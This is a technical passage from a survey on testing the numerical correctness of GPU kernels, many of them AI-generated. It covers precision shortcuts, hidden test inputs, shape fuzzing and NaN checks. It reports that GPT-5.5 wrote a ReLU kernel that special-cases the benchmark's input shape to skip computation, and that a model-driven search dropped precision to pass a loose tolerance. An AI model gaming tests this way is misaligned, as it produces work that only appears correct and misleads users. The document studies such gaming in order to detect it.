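Matrix multiplication on tensor cores also violates the model in another way. The hardware can cut off the extra digits of a running total instead of rounding it, which biases every step toward zero. Shi's measurements found this bias on both GPUs. numoracle therefore assumes no cancellation and, leaving out a tiny term for underflow, allows an accumulation error of

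(K + 2⌈K/b⌉) × 2u × (sum of absolute products),

where b is the number of products that the hardware adds at a time. The measurements suggested a b of 16 for the newer GPU and 8 for the A100. With K = 4,096 and b = 16, the factor is 5.5e-4, more than twice the worst case for ordinary rounding and 21 times the probabilistic factor. So the √n bound, the main benefit of the probabilistic analysis, is not available for accumulation on this hardware.

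These hardware models are based on sampled measurements. Before testing on a new GPU, Shi compares each mathematical function with fp64 on about four million inputs, which takes less than a minute. The first formula for tensor cores allowed too little error. On the A100, a test with one large product and many tiny ones produced errors of up to 1.97 times the formula's limit. The current formula allows for the errors in all 240 configurations of that test. Even for standard functions, documentation can't replace such measurements. PyTorch's fp32 square root on a CPU differed from the correctly rounded result on 17% of the samples Shi tried.

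Some faults go undetected because a correct kernel could have produced the same output. A checker that accepts every legal output must accept these outputs too, however tight its bounds are. Three of the eight mutants that numoracle missed are normalization kernels that add their small constant in the wrong place. This changes the result by about one part in a million on ordinary rows, far less than a bf16 rounding. numoracle caught every instance on near-degenerate rows, where the result changes by orders of magnitude. Another missed mutant, in Unsloth's rotary embeddings, was more accurate than the original kernel.

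Pooling the results of repeated tests should average out rounding noise and leave recurring faults, but it would also leave the consistent biases that correct kernels have. The gradient from Unsloth's correct rotary-embedding kernel, for example, deviated from the fp64 value in the same direction in every run. A pooled test would therefore need a bound on such biases first. Checking more detailed output is simpler. Two faults in Liger's cross-entropy kernel did not show up in the average loss but did when the kernel returned a loss for every row.

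Someone has to write the precision plan, because it can't be calculated. If the plan is stricter than the kernel's design, numoracle can reject a good kernel, which happened during development when one of Shi's plans listed a bf16 product as fp32. If the plan is more permissive than the design, the extra allowance hides faults. A library's developers can describe what their kernels do, and the descriptions for Liger's kernels took 10 to 29 lines each. For generated kernels, the benchmark's designers have to decide in advance which roundings they will accept. For instance, a kernel might split a long matrix product into parts and store the partial sums in bf16, which is legitimate only if the plan allows it. So far, numoracle does not check the plan against the kernel's code.

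## Computing in lower precision than the task asks for

KernelBench's fp32 tasks fix the format of the input and output arrays but not the precision of the arithmetic in between, so a candidate kernel can compute in a 16-bit format. This is often the easiest way to make a kernel faster, and the output can still pass the correctness check. Benchmark designers disagree about whether it is cheating. Neural networks often run well in 16 bits, but a small rounding bias in a single layer has ruined a training run.

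### Four ways to trade accuracy for speed

The largest gains come from converting fp32 inputs to fp16 or bf16 before a matrix product, so that tensor cores can multiply them faster. The 16-bit tiles also use half as much fast memory. Many of the conversion's rounding errors cancel in a long sum, and whether the rest show up in a test depends on the inputs. The table gives estimates for an inner product of 4,096 terms with an fp32 accumulator.

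| Inputs | Typical size of result | Typical error, fp16 inputs | Typical error, bf16 inputs | Error allowed at a tolerance of 1e-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1,024 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.065, but 0.001 for results near zero |

With inputs between 0 and 1, the tolerance is more than 20 times the typical bf16 error, so even the worst of several million outputs should pass. Most outputs of the same kernel would fail if the inputs were normally distributed. A plain matrix product with bf16 inputs should pass all the hidden tests of Zhang and colleagues, because they multiply all the inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1, which never turns an array of positive numbers into one of mixed signs.

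A kernel can also keep its accumulator in 16 bits. This saves register space, and the tensor cores of some GPUs run faster with an fp16 accumulator than with an fp32 one. The error grows with the length of the sum, because each addition rounds a running total that may be thousands of times larger than the new term.

GPUs have hardware units that approximate exponentials and reciprocals in very few instructions, so operations such as softmax and GELU run faster with them than with the more accurate library functions. CUDA's fast exponential multiplies x by log2(e), then uses the hardware to raise 2 to that power. Rounding the product causes a relative error that grows with x. At x = 80 it can reach about 5e-6, or 80 times the unit roundoff of fp32, which is still small compared with the error of a 16-bit format. The attention kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift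 Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) produces some of its exponentials directly in bf16, and the format alone can cause an error of 0.4% in each.

The last shortcut is to truncate numbers when storing them. A bf16 number has the same layout as the upper half of an fp32 number, so a kernel can copy those 16 bits and drop the rest. This saves the few instructions that rounding takes, but the gain is small on recent NVIDIA chips, which can round in a single instruction. Truncation doubles the largest possible error and moves every value toward zero, by about 0.3% on average. If a later operation adds 4,096 positive values, the total is also about 0.3% too small. With rounding to nearest, most of the errors would cancel, leaving an error of about 0.003%.

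### Stanford's fp16 convolution

In May 2025, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)* presented five kernels from a search that used OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One, a convolution, took 0.795 milliseconds on an L40S GPU, while PyTorch's fp32 version took 1.41.

The search log shows how the kernel lost precision. The first version took 7.02 milliseconds. In round 2, the search turned the convolution into a matrix product on fp16 tensor cores, and the time fell from 7.54 to 3.46 milliseconds. A later version used a "hi/lo" split, a standard way to recover the lost digits. It stores each fp32 number x as two fp16 numbers, x rounded to fp16 and the remainder. Multiplying two such numbers takes three fp16 products if the kernel ignores the product of the two remainders. In round 11, the model proposed dropping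 the split "if the resulting accuracy is acceptable". The kernel from that round was slower than the one before, but the final code, two rounds later, also omits the split, though it keeps an fp32 accumulator.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab disclosed this in its post, explaining that KernelBench's tolerance of 1e-2 makes lower-precision solutions valid. The kernel probably passed by a wide margin. Each output is a sum of 363 products, and a typical output is about 0.6 with normally distributed inputs and PyTorch's default initial weights. Converting the inputs and weights to fp16 should then cause a typical error of 0.0002 and a largest error among the 29 million outputs of about 0.001, which is a tenth of the absolute tolerance. The kernel would probably fail at KernelBench's later default fp32 tolerance of 1e-4.

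The search did much worse when PyTorch also used fp16. Its fp32 matrix multiplication matched PyTorch's speed, but its fp16 matrix multiplication ran at 52% of PyTorch's speed and its fp16 attention kernel at 9%. The lab suggests that part of the fp32 gains came from a weak baseline, because fp32 code is less common today and often less optimized on recent hardware.

### TF32 in the baseline

PyTorch can also trade precision for speed by using TF32, a format with a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 10 explicit significand bits. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly give the total of 19 bits as the length of the mantissa. A user can turn TF32 on with one line of code, and it makes matrix products that are limited by arithmetic up to eight times as fast. If the baseline runs without TF32, a candidate can show a large speedup just by turning it on.

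Zhang and colleagues therefore timed PyTorch with TF32 enabled and also applied their hidden tests. GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup on the tasks it solved fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. None of the seven models beat the faster baseline on average at any of the three levels.

TF32 accounts for most of the drop. On Level 2, where matrix products and convolutions take up most of the time, accounting for TF32 alone reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden tests reduced it further to 0.85x. On Level 1, the hidden tests reduced the speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and accounting for TF32 then reduced it to 0.90x. Weighted by the number of tasks in each level, TF32 explains roughly 75% to 85% of the overall drop, depending on how the Level 3 drop is divided between TF32 and the hidden tests. This estimate uses logarithms because speedups multiply.

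But the new baseline may overcorrect. Zhang and colleagues replaced PyTorch's time but kept the kernels that the models had written for an fp32 task. They acknowledge that this penalizes models that leave matrix products to cuBLAS. In one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5 used cuBLAS for the matrix product and fused the four operations that follow. Its kernel scored 0.21x, taking almost five times as long as PyTorch. The paper attributes this to fusion saving little when the matrix product dominates the running time, but a more likely reason is that the kernel's cuBLAS call was still running in full fp32. A small saving cannot make a kernel five times slower, and the four operations account for only about 0.15 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds.

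In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to optimize for bf16 and converted the reference and its inputs to that format, so both sides used the same precision. GPT-5.5 then reached 0.90x on Level 1, 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on Level 3, and its kernel for the task above went from 0.21x to 1.70x. Tensor cores multiply bf16 numbers twice as fast as TF32 numbers, so the memory traffic that fusion saves makes up a larger part of the running time. But GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks. Its correctness on Level 2 fell from 99% in fp32 to 84.5%, even though the bf16 tolerance was ten times as loose.

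### When a shortcut counts as cheating

Lin and colleagues list computing an fp32 task in fp16 as reward hacking. But they permit lower precision if the input and output formats match the task and the results meet a tight tolerance, because some problems don't need all the digits of fp32. KernelBench's original rule was the same except that its tolerance was loose. Both rules are easy to enforce because nobody has to search the code for conversions, but the verdict depends on the test inputs. The same bf16 conversion can pass easily on inputs between 0 and 1 and fail on normally distributed ones.

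Shah and Shrestha constrain the calculation itself by requiring a kernel with fp16 inputs to keep its running total in fp32. Their verifier counts a missing fp32 accumulator as a broken contract. This requirement is stricter, but developers know exactly what to write to meet it.

A benchmark can also specify the permitted format in the task and use it for the baseline, as Zhang and colleagues did with bf16. The 33 quantized tasks in SOL-ExecBench specify FP8 or NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. Developers can also declare the precision of their own kernels. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* lists the values that its kernel rounds to bf16 and compares the resulting gradients with those from a separate fp32 version. The kernel adds corrections near the start of each sequence, where rounding needs particular care, and avoids higher precision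 elsewhere.

Declaring the format is the fairest basis for comparing speeds, since both sides then do the same work. It also makes low precision a requirement rather than a shortcut, and the model can find it hard to implement correctly. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included six quantization tasks, in which the kernel has to calculate scales, convert numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit integers and convert the results back. Five systems attempted each task, and all 30 attempts failed. The four stronger systems produced code that compiled in 42% of their attempts, so syntax was not the main obstacle.

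The tests for these tasks were fairly loose. They allowed a relative error of 5% to 10% and also limited the root-mean-square error and the cosine similarity, which measures whether two arrays point in the same direction. Cosine similarity alone would accept a kernel that does not multiply by the scale. In one test mode, Wang and colleagues made a few inputs 50 times larger. This is a hard case for quantization because the largest value often sets the scale, leaving only a few integer steps for ordinary values.

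### Inputs that expose the shortcut

To detect a low-precision accumulator, Shah and Shrestha give the kernel fp16 inputs and convert the same rounded numbers back to fp32 for the reference. Both versions then start from identical values, so any difference comes from the arithmetic. A kernel with an fp32 accumulator passed at every length they tried, but with an fp16 accumulator the error reached 0.035 at 2,048 terms, above their limit of 0.02. Tests on short rows would therefore have missed the fault. They ran this test on kernels from a public collection, all of which the original developers' harness had accepted. It caught 352 of them, or 13.8% of those it applied to.

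A tester can make the difference much larger by choosing the values. If a row contains 4,096, then a thousand ones, then −4,096, an fp32 accumulator gives exactly 1,000 in any order. An fp16 accumulator that adds from left to right gives 0, because 4,097 rounds to 4,096 after each one is added. A kernel that adds in a tree combines most of the ones with each other first and loses very little, so the test also needs rows with large values spread throughout.

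Similar inputs can expose a kernel that converts its inputs to lower precision before a matrix product. Suppose one row holds 1,024 copies of 1 + 2^-12 and 1,024 copies of −1, and the kernel multiplies each by 1 and adds the products. The exact answer is 0.25, and fp32 arithmetic gives it. In fp16, bf16 and TF32, 1 + 2^-12 rounds to 1, so the answer is 0. A kernel with the hi/lo split would still return 0.25. If the task permits TF32, the tester can use 1 + 2^-10 instead, which TF32 and fp16 represent exactly but bf16 does not.

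### What small errors do in training

Whether such errors matter depends on what later computation does to them. The best evidence comes from attention, the operation that lets each token in a text use information from the others. Each token has a query, a key and a value. The kernel compares a token's query with all the keys, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values. In training, a backward pass then calculates the gradients used to update the model's parameters.

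In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) investigated a failure that users had been reporting for more than two years. When they trained GPT-2 with FlashAttention in bf16, the loss exploded after several thousand steps. They recorded the training data from a failed run and replayed it in the same order, changing one part of the calculation at a time. The failure still occurred without tiling. It also occurred when only the second layer used FlashAttention, and replacing FlashAttention with ordinary attention in that layer alone prevented it.

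They traced the error to the attention output O, which the backward pass uses again. For each token, it multiplies O by the gradient of O, element by element, and adds up the products to get a number δ. When Qiu and Yao computed O in fp32 for this step and left everything else in bf16, training was stable. The error in δ affects the gradient of the weights that produce the queries:

gradient error = α × Σ_t (δ_low − δ_high)_t × (PK)_tᵀ X_t.

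Here t runs over the tokens, α is a constant, P holds the softmax weights, K holds the keys, and X_t is the layer's input for token t. The matrices (PK)_tᵀ X_t were very similar across tokens and training steps, and the errors in δ added up to a positive total in the steps before the failure. The updates therefore kept pushing the weights in the same direction. Most of the terms would have cancelled if the matrices had differed widely between tokens, or if the errors had been positive and negative equally often.

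The bias in δ came from the bf16 additions that combine the softmax weights with the values. Qiu and Yao made a small change to the softmax calculation that reduced this bias, and training became stable. The original kernel would probably have passed an ordinary comparison of outputs, because its individual errors were typical for bf16.

*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes a related failure in which the attention outputs were accurate but the gradients were wrong. The gradient grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 nats higher than in an otherwise identical run with fp32 attention. A language model with that much extra loss gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average.

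The error arises because rounding breaks a property of softmax. Adding the same constant to all of a token's scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the gradients of those scores must sum to zero. After conversion to bf16, their sum is slightly off zero. The gradient of the query is the sum of all the keys, each multiplied by its score's gradient. If the keys share a large component, it should cancel in this sum, but the rounded gradients leave part of it behind. Random keys have almost no common component, which helps explain why tests on random inputs miss the problem.

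The proposed fix restores the zero sum after the conversion. It reduced the gradient errors to the level of fp32 attention and gave the same final loss, but made each training step take 4.7% longer. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* also finds that training can be stable even when the gradients are wrong, and that no repair to the forward pass removes the remaining error. Stability was the main test of Qiu and Yao's fix, so their experiments don't show that the gradients were accurate afterwards.

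### What small errors do in a deployed model

*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested generated kernels inside the software that would use them. Its 31 tasks came from code changes that developers had merged into PyTorch and two programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. Five models attempted each task. The researchers first ran the project's unit tests, then put the kernel into the full program and measured the accuracy and response time of a model that used it.

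Of the 155 attempts, 67 passed every unit test, but only 29 also kept the model's accuracy and speed. Averaged over the five models, 48% of the kernels that passed their unit tests also preserved accuracy. Some of the others may have failed because of ordinary bugs that the unit tests missed, rather than rounding.

In one case, Huang and colleagues do attribute the loss to rounding. The kernel performs matrix products for a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The original version computes each sum in order and rounds the total to bf16 before storing it. The generated version splits each sum into parts that run in parallel, rounds each part to the output's format and adds it to the result in memory. The last few additions therefore happen in the output's format, in an order that can change from run to run. The generated kernel passed its unit tests, but the model's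 score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell.

This was a mismatch rather than a clear precision shortcut. If the output format is more precise than bf16, the generated kernel skips a coarse rounding that the original performs, so it may have been more accurate in that respect. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower score to tiny differences that build up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens. They describe the changes in rounding and summation order together, so it is unclear which one lowered the score.

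They argue that a unit test can hardly have the right tolerance for such a kernel, because the acceptable error depends on the model, the length of its answers and the precision of everything around it. A full-model test measures the harm directly, but it is less sensitive. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for a model that solves 80% of them, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. A kernel that lowers the score by half a point could easily pass. The result also applies only to the model and settings tested. A kernel that is harmless there may still reduce accuracy in a model with more layers or longer answers.

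## Choosing the values, shapes and number formats to test

Even with a well-chosen tolerance, a test can catch a faulty kernel only if its inputs expose the fault. Many benchmarks draw all their inputs from one distribution, in one shape and one number format, so some kinds of fault never show, however often the test runs.

### Why more random draws do not help

ReLU changes only negative numbers, so a kernel that omits it still returns the right answer if every input lies between 0 and 1. Softmax kernels normally subtract a row's largest value before taking exponentials, because e^x overflows fp32 once x exceeds about 88.7. A kernel that skips this step never overflows on inputs below 1. Du and colleagues give both examples and point out that new random seeds cannot expose either fault. This may also be why Ouyang and colleagues found no kernel that passed a 5-trial test but failed a 100-trial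 test.

Testing only fixed shapes can also miss faults. A kernel usually divides its work into blocks and needs extra code for the remainder when the size is not a multiple of the block size. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) gives a textbook matrix multiplication that computes one output element per thread and launches M × N / 1024 blocks of 1,024 threads. The division rounds down, so the kernel is correct only if M × N is a multiple of 1,024. KernelBench's first task uses only square matrices of size 4,096, which meet this condition. For two 100 × 100 matrices, the kernel would launch 9 blocks and leave 784 of the 10,000 output elements unwritten.

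Other faults appear only with a combination of values that random sampling almost never produces. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes one from Sakana's archive. The task runs a transposed convolution, takes the smallest value across 16 channels, sums these minima over 64 rows, applies GELU and adds a bias. In the generated kernel, the loop that combines the partial sums stops one step early, so it adds only half of the minima.

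The minimum of 16 values centered on zero is almost always negative. Both the half sum and the full sum are therefore far below zero, where GELU's output is close to zero. The error would exceed the tolerance of 0.01 only if the half sum rose above about −2.7. In 400,000 simulated outputs it never rose above −3.7, and the two programs never differed by more than 0.0005. Smaller inputs might have exposed the fault by moving the sum toward zero, unless the convolution's bias terms kept it low.

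Biberstein and colleagues used a solver instead of random inputs to examine 6,988 Level 2 kernels in the archive, all of which had passed KernelBench's check. They found that 600 (8.6%) were wrong.

### Four hidden distributions

KernelBench's ReLU task uses a 4,096 × 393,216 matrix with every element between 0 and 1, so ReLU has no effect on it. The prompt includes the function that generates this matrix, which reveals both the shape and the range. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returns its input unchanged if the shape is 4,096 × 393,216 and runs a ReLU kernel otherwise. The program passed the standard test with a speedup of 374x, the highest that Zhang and colleagues observed.

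Their hidden tests keep the benchmark's random inputs and multiply them by four factors:

- 1, which repeats the standard test;
- 3, to expose overflow and rounding errors that grow with the inputs;
- 0.01, to expose underflow and division by a very small variance;
- −1, to exercise code for negative numbers.

The tests scale only floating-point inputs, not integers. Zeros stay zero, so a triangular matrix remains triangular. A kernel must pass with all four scaling factors, but the harness times it only on the original inputs. The ReLU shortcut fails when the tests negate the inputs, with errors of up to 1.0.

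Across the seven models, 35 of the 250 tasks had at least one passing result that then failed the hidden tests, and 26 of those tasks were in Level 1. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed the most failures. Only about 30% of those failures also appeared when the inputs were multiplied by 3 or 0.01, so the factors mostly catch different faults.

The changes in scale exposed a numerical fault in a GPT-5.5 kernel for group normalization. The kernel computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. When the values are large compared with their spread, these two terms are nearly equal, and subtracting them loses most of the accurate digits. The error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, but rose to 0.236 when they were scaled by 3 and to 0.089 when they were scaled by 0.01.

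Scaling does not cause this problem directly, because multiplying every value in the group by 3 multiplies both terms by 9 and leaves the relative error about the same. In this kernel, the activation function and bias before the normalization probably changed the ratio of the mean to the spread. Adding a constant to the values would test the formula more directly. For values around 10,000 with a variance of 1, the mean square is about 100,000,001. Neighboring fp32 numbers are 8 apart at that size, so the kernel cannot get a variance of 1.

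The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab instead added a function to KernelBench v0.1 that draws from normal, uniform, Laplace, exponential and lognormal distributions. The normal, Laplace and uniform options produce negative numbers about half the time, so any of them would have caught the ReLU shortcut. But the tasks don't use the function by default.

A model could also learn to anticipate four fixed factors. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel and write inputs that test its assumptions. They also removed the input generator and the task's dimensions from the prompt and regenerated the kernels. The hacks their audit had confirmed no longer worked, but the model writing the kernels no longer knew which shapes to optimize for.

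### Whether to vary the shape

The hidden tests never change the shape, because Zhang and colleagues consider specializing a kernel to one shape a legitimate optimization. If a loop has a constant length, the compiler can unroll it and keep the intermediate values in registers. The dimensions also determine how many threads to launch, how much fast memory to reserve and whether a thread can load four numbers at once. Testing other shapes would penalize kernels for using this information. It also would not have caught the ReLU shortcut, since that program computes ReLU correctly for every other shape.

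Lange and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that many generated kernels are impractical in real programs because they cannot handle different shapes and precisions. Their robust-kbench checks each kernel on several configurations. They also timed optimized kernels on shapes the search had not used. Kernels for layer normalization and for a linear layer with ReLU lost performance, while those for a ResNet block kept their advantage. This comparison concerns speed, so it does not show how often specialized kernels return wrong results.

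Production data suggest that tests can fix the dimensions set by a model's architecture and vary the rest. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from recordings of Alibaba clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. It has 440 shapes for 30 operators, including 56 for RMSNorm. The architecture fixes the width of a layer, for example, but the number of tokens changes from request to request, from a single token while the model is generating text to thousands in a long prompt. A kernel for such a system can therefore reasonably hard-code the layer width but not the number of tokens. A kernel that supports only one shape is also safe if it stops with an error on any other.

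Changing the shape can expose faults unrelated to shape, because it changes the size of the outputs relative to the tolerance. Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench's softmax task accepts a kernel that skips half the output positions and another that stores every value one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, where the outputs are larger, the two kernels had errors of up to 0.00077 and 0.00065, well above the fp32 tolerance of 0.0001 for outputs of this size.

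### Schema-aware fuzzing

A fuzzer generates test inputs automatically, but most random combinations of shapes are invalid. Matrix multiplication, for example, requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* solves this with a schema that gives the same name to dimensions that must match across an operator's inputs. For matrix multiplication, the inputs are A[M, K] and B[K, N]. For attention, the queries are [M, D], and the keys and values are both [N, D]. The fuzzer picks one size for each name and builds all the inputs from these sizes, so their shapes are always compatible.

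The lists of sizes deliberately mix ordinary values with boundary values. The list for a row length, for instance, is 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. Each test then follows the same steps:

1. The fuzzer derives the sizes and values from a stored master seed, so it can generate the same case again.
2. A reference program computes the answer on the CPU in fp64 and rounds it to the format under test.
3. The checker compares the candidate's output with this answer, using a fixed absolute tolerance for each operator and format. It also looks for NaN and infinities.
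4. If the candidate fails, the tool saves the exact inputs and searches for the smallest shape that still fails.

For one faulty softmax kernel, the smallest failing case was a single row of three fp16 numbers. A developer can work through a case like this by hand, which is hardly possible with a matrix of 1.6 billion elements.

Sarkar tested the method on 24 kernels, some of them CPU stand-ins for GPU code, with 30 inputs per kernel and number format. It caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added a correct and a faulty version of FlashAttention, the method gave each of the 26 kernels the same verdict on five GPU models.

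Sarkar planted the faults, basing them on documented mistakes of language models. The results therefore show which kinds of fault the method can catch, but not how often generated kernels contain them. Some of the faults are easy to find. The faulty GELU kernel omits a factor of 0.5, so every output is twice what it should be. Sarkar counts it among the kernels that a fixed-shape benchmark check would pass, but KernelBench's check should reject it. For an input of 1, the error is 0.84, while even a tolerance of 1e-2 allows only about 0.02. The faulty LeakyReLU kernel, however, uses the wrong slope for negative numbers, and a test with inputs between 0 and 1 would miss that.

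A softmax kernel with a faulty tail mask shows why tests should vary shapes. The kernel loads each row into a block whose length is a power of two. If the row is shorter than the block, the empty places should be filled with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The faulty kernel fills them with 0 instead, and since e^0 is 1, each empty place adds 1 to the sum before any rescaling. A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so the fault has no effect. The kernel failed 13 of 30 randomly chosen tests and 6 of 10 with boundary sizes, but 0 of 10 with regular sizes.

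The kernel probably passed some of the boundary tests because of the values they used. If the largest number in a row is 9, its exponential is about 8,100, and an extra 1 in the sum hardly matters. If all the numbers in a short row are around −5, each exponential is less than 0.01 and the extra 1 dominates the sum. A short row of negative numbers is therefore a much better test for this fault than a short row of random ones.

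### Comparing input strategies

*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compares seven ways of choosing inputs on the same 26 kernels. Each kernel ran eight times per strategy, so each strategy has 80 runs of faulty kernels and 128 of correct ones. The input values are uniform between −10 and 10, except in the last two rows of the table.

| Inputs | Faulty runs caught (of 80) | Correct runs rejected (of 128) |
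|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes: 128, 256, 512 | 51 | 0 |
| Mixed sizes and formats (the default) | 57 | 0 |
| Mixed sizes, fp32 only | 59 | 0 |
| Mixed sizes, fp16 only | 59 | 3 |
| Boundary sizes: 1, 3, 7 | 62 | 0 |
| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 75 | 93 |
| Zeros, tiny, large and non-finite values | 79 | 120 |

The two strategies with non-finite inputs caught the most faults, but they also rejected most correct runs because the checker fails any output that contains NaN, even when the reference returns NaN too. Boundary sizes did best among the other strategies, catching one faulty softmax kernel in all eight runs and the other in five, while regular sizes caught neither.

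Using only boundary sizes can make other faults harder to find. One faulty attention kernel omits the division by √D, where D is the length of each query. Tests with the default inputs caught it in half the runs and tests with the boundary inputs in a quarter, probably because the missing division has no effect when D is 1. Another kernel overwrites its running total in a matrix product instead of adding to it, which makes no difference when there is only one term. A test set therefore needs both ordinary and boundary sizes. Small differences in the table, such as 57 against 59, mean little with eight runs per kernel.

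### Testing each number format

In the table, testing only fp32 caught as many faults as testing only fp16. Sarkar planted mistakes in formulas, masks and loops but none in precision, so this result doesn't show that the number format hardly matters.

Production systems mostly use formats other than fp32, KernelBench's default. Of the 30 operators in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, 19 run mainly in bf16 and 5 in FP8, while only 2 run in fp32. Results in one format are also a poor guide to results in another. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to optimize for bf16, Claude Sonnet 4.6's correctness on Level 2 fell from 94.8% to 38.1%, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 96.9% to 59.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 83% to 97% on Level 1. The models wrote new kernels for this experiment and the tolerance was looser, so these changes can't be attributed to the format alone.

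The 16-bit formats expose different faults. In fp16, e^x overflows once x exceeds about 11.1, so a kernel that works in fp32 may return infinity. In bf16 the same exponential does not overflow, but a running total that increases by ones stops at 256. Sarkar's fuzzer tests fp16 instead of bf16 because NumPy, the Python library it uses, has no bf16 type. The fuzzer can therefore miss faults that appear only with bf16's shorter significand.

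### The limit on harsh inputs

Larger inputs may expose faults that mild ones hide, but they can also make correct kernels fail, as in Du and colleagues' sum of 4,096 mixed-sign terms scaled by 300.

When a plain loop adds 4,096 normally distributed inputs in fp32, the rounding error is typically about 0.00007. Multiplying the inputs by 300 raises the error to about 0.02, twice the tolerance for a result near zero. If the inputs are instead numbers between 0 and 1, scaled by 300, they add up to about 600,000, so the tolerance is about 6,000. Tests that need large values should therefore give them all the same sign.

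Long sums can have a similar effect without any scaling. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a correct textbook matrix multiplication to KernelBench's matrix-vector task, and the check rejected it. The largest difference from the reference output was 53.5, which they attribute to numerical error.

Du and colleagues also reconstructed a fuzzer in the style of Sarkar's, with magnitudes spread over six orders, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. This result may not apply to Sarkar's own fuzzer, which uses values between −10 and 10 by default and rejected none of the 15 correct kernels. Du and colleagues had made a similar mistake with Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests. In an early version of their audit, they guessed that the large inputs were normally distributed numbers multiplied by 10,000, and correct kernels failed. The actual factor is 3, which is far too small to cause these failures.

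To prevent such errors, Du and colleagues use a validity gate. For each task, they run a trusted CUDA kernel on every proposed input before using that input to judge other kernels. If the trusted kernel's output differs from the reference by more than the tolerance, they discard the input. The gate is useful even when the person or model writing the tests knows about the limit. Du and colleagues described the limit to a language model that wrote targeted inputs, and the gate still rejected 6% of the model's test suites, all for exceeding the limit.

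Zhang and colleagues used a weaker check, which screened references for non-finite values. It removed 2 of their 1,000 combinations of task and factor, but it cannot detect inputs on which two correct kernels return different finite results.

A gate with a single trusted kernel might keep inputs on which another correct kernel fails, because the trusted kernel adds numbers in only one order. Using several trusted kernels that sum in a loop, in a tree and in tiles would cover more of the legitimate variation. A trusted kernel may also have a rare bug, in which case the gate discards the inputs that would expose it. Before discarding an input, a tester can compare the reference's results in fp32 and fp64. If they agree closely but the trusted kernel's result differs, the trusted kernel probably has a bug.

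### A small test set for softmax

The following cases would test a softmax kernel meant for rows of any length. Each pairs a shape with values chosen to expose particular faults. Several of these faults come from Du and colleagues' list of planted faults.

| Rows × columns | Values | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 × 393,216 | Uniform between 0 and 1, as in KernelBench | Wrong indices, skipped output, softmax over parts of a row |
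| 5 × 3 | Between −205 and −200 | Padding with 0, a maximum that starts at 0 |
| 5 × 1,025 | Between 0 and 1, except for a 10 in the last column | A skipped last element |
| 5 × 1,000 | Between 100 and 101 | Missing subtraction of the maximum |
| 5 × 10,000 | Rising steadily from −10 to 10 | A running total that the kernel does not rescale |
| 64 × 256 | Normally distributed | Faults specific to a number format, when run in each one |

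The test set includes the benchmark's own input because its ordinary random values are good at exposing wrong indices. In an array of mostly zeros, a wrong index often reads another zero, so the output doesn't change. Du and colleagues found 90 planted faults that only dense random inputs caught.

The rows of very negative values catch kernels that pad with 0 or start their search for the maximum at 0 instead of minus infinity. Either fault produces a maximum of 0, so the exponentials of the row's actual values underflow to zero in fp32 and the row no longer sums to 1.

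The 10 in the last column makes a skipped element visible. If a kernel omits the last of 1,025 similar numbers from its sum, the other outputs are only about 0.1% too large, but with a 10 there, they are about 13 times too large. The rising row tests kernels that process a long row in pieces and keep a running maximum. These kernels have to rescale the total so far whenever the maximum increases, a step that Sarkar's faulty FlashAttention kernel omits.

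All of these inputs should first go through the validity gate. The checker can then compare each output with an fp64 reference, using the scaled error measures of Agarwal and colleagues and their check that every row sums to 1. The five small cases contain about 77,000 numbers in total, compared with 1.6 billion in the benchmark's own input, so they add almost no time. A benchmark with fixed shapes can put most of the same values into its full-length rows, but it will not test how the kernel handles a remainder.

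## Checks that need no tolerance

Some properties of a kernel are right or wrong regardless of rounding, such as whether NaNs appear where they should and whether two runs produce the same bytes. Checking these properties can expose faults that a tolerance hides, and nobody can blame a failure on too strict a tolerance. Shah and Shrestha built an audit around such checks and rejected 39.5% of 2,638 generated kernels that another project had already accepted.

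### NaNs and infinities

To test how a kernel handles non-finite values, the tester puts NaN, infinity and minus infinity at known positions in the input and runs both the candidate and the reference. The two outputs must have NaNs in the same places, and infinities in the same places with the same signs. The check does not compare finite values, so rounding can affect it only when an output is close to the largest number the format can hold.

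A kernel can easily mishandle NaN. A simple ReLU returns x if x > 0 and otherwise returns 0. Because NaN > 0 is false, this code turns NaN into 0, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. A kernel that finds the largest number in a row can also lose a NaN, because CUDA's standard maximum function returns the other argument when one is NaN.

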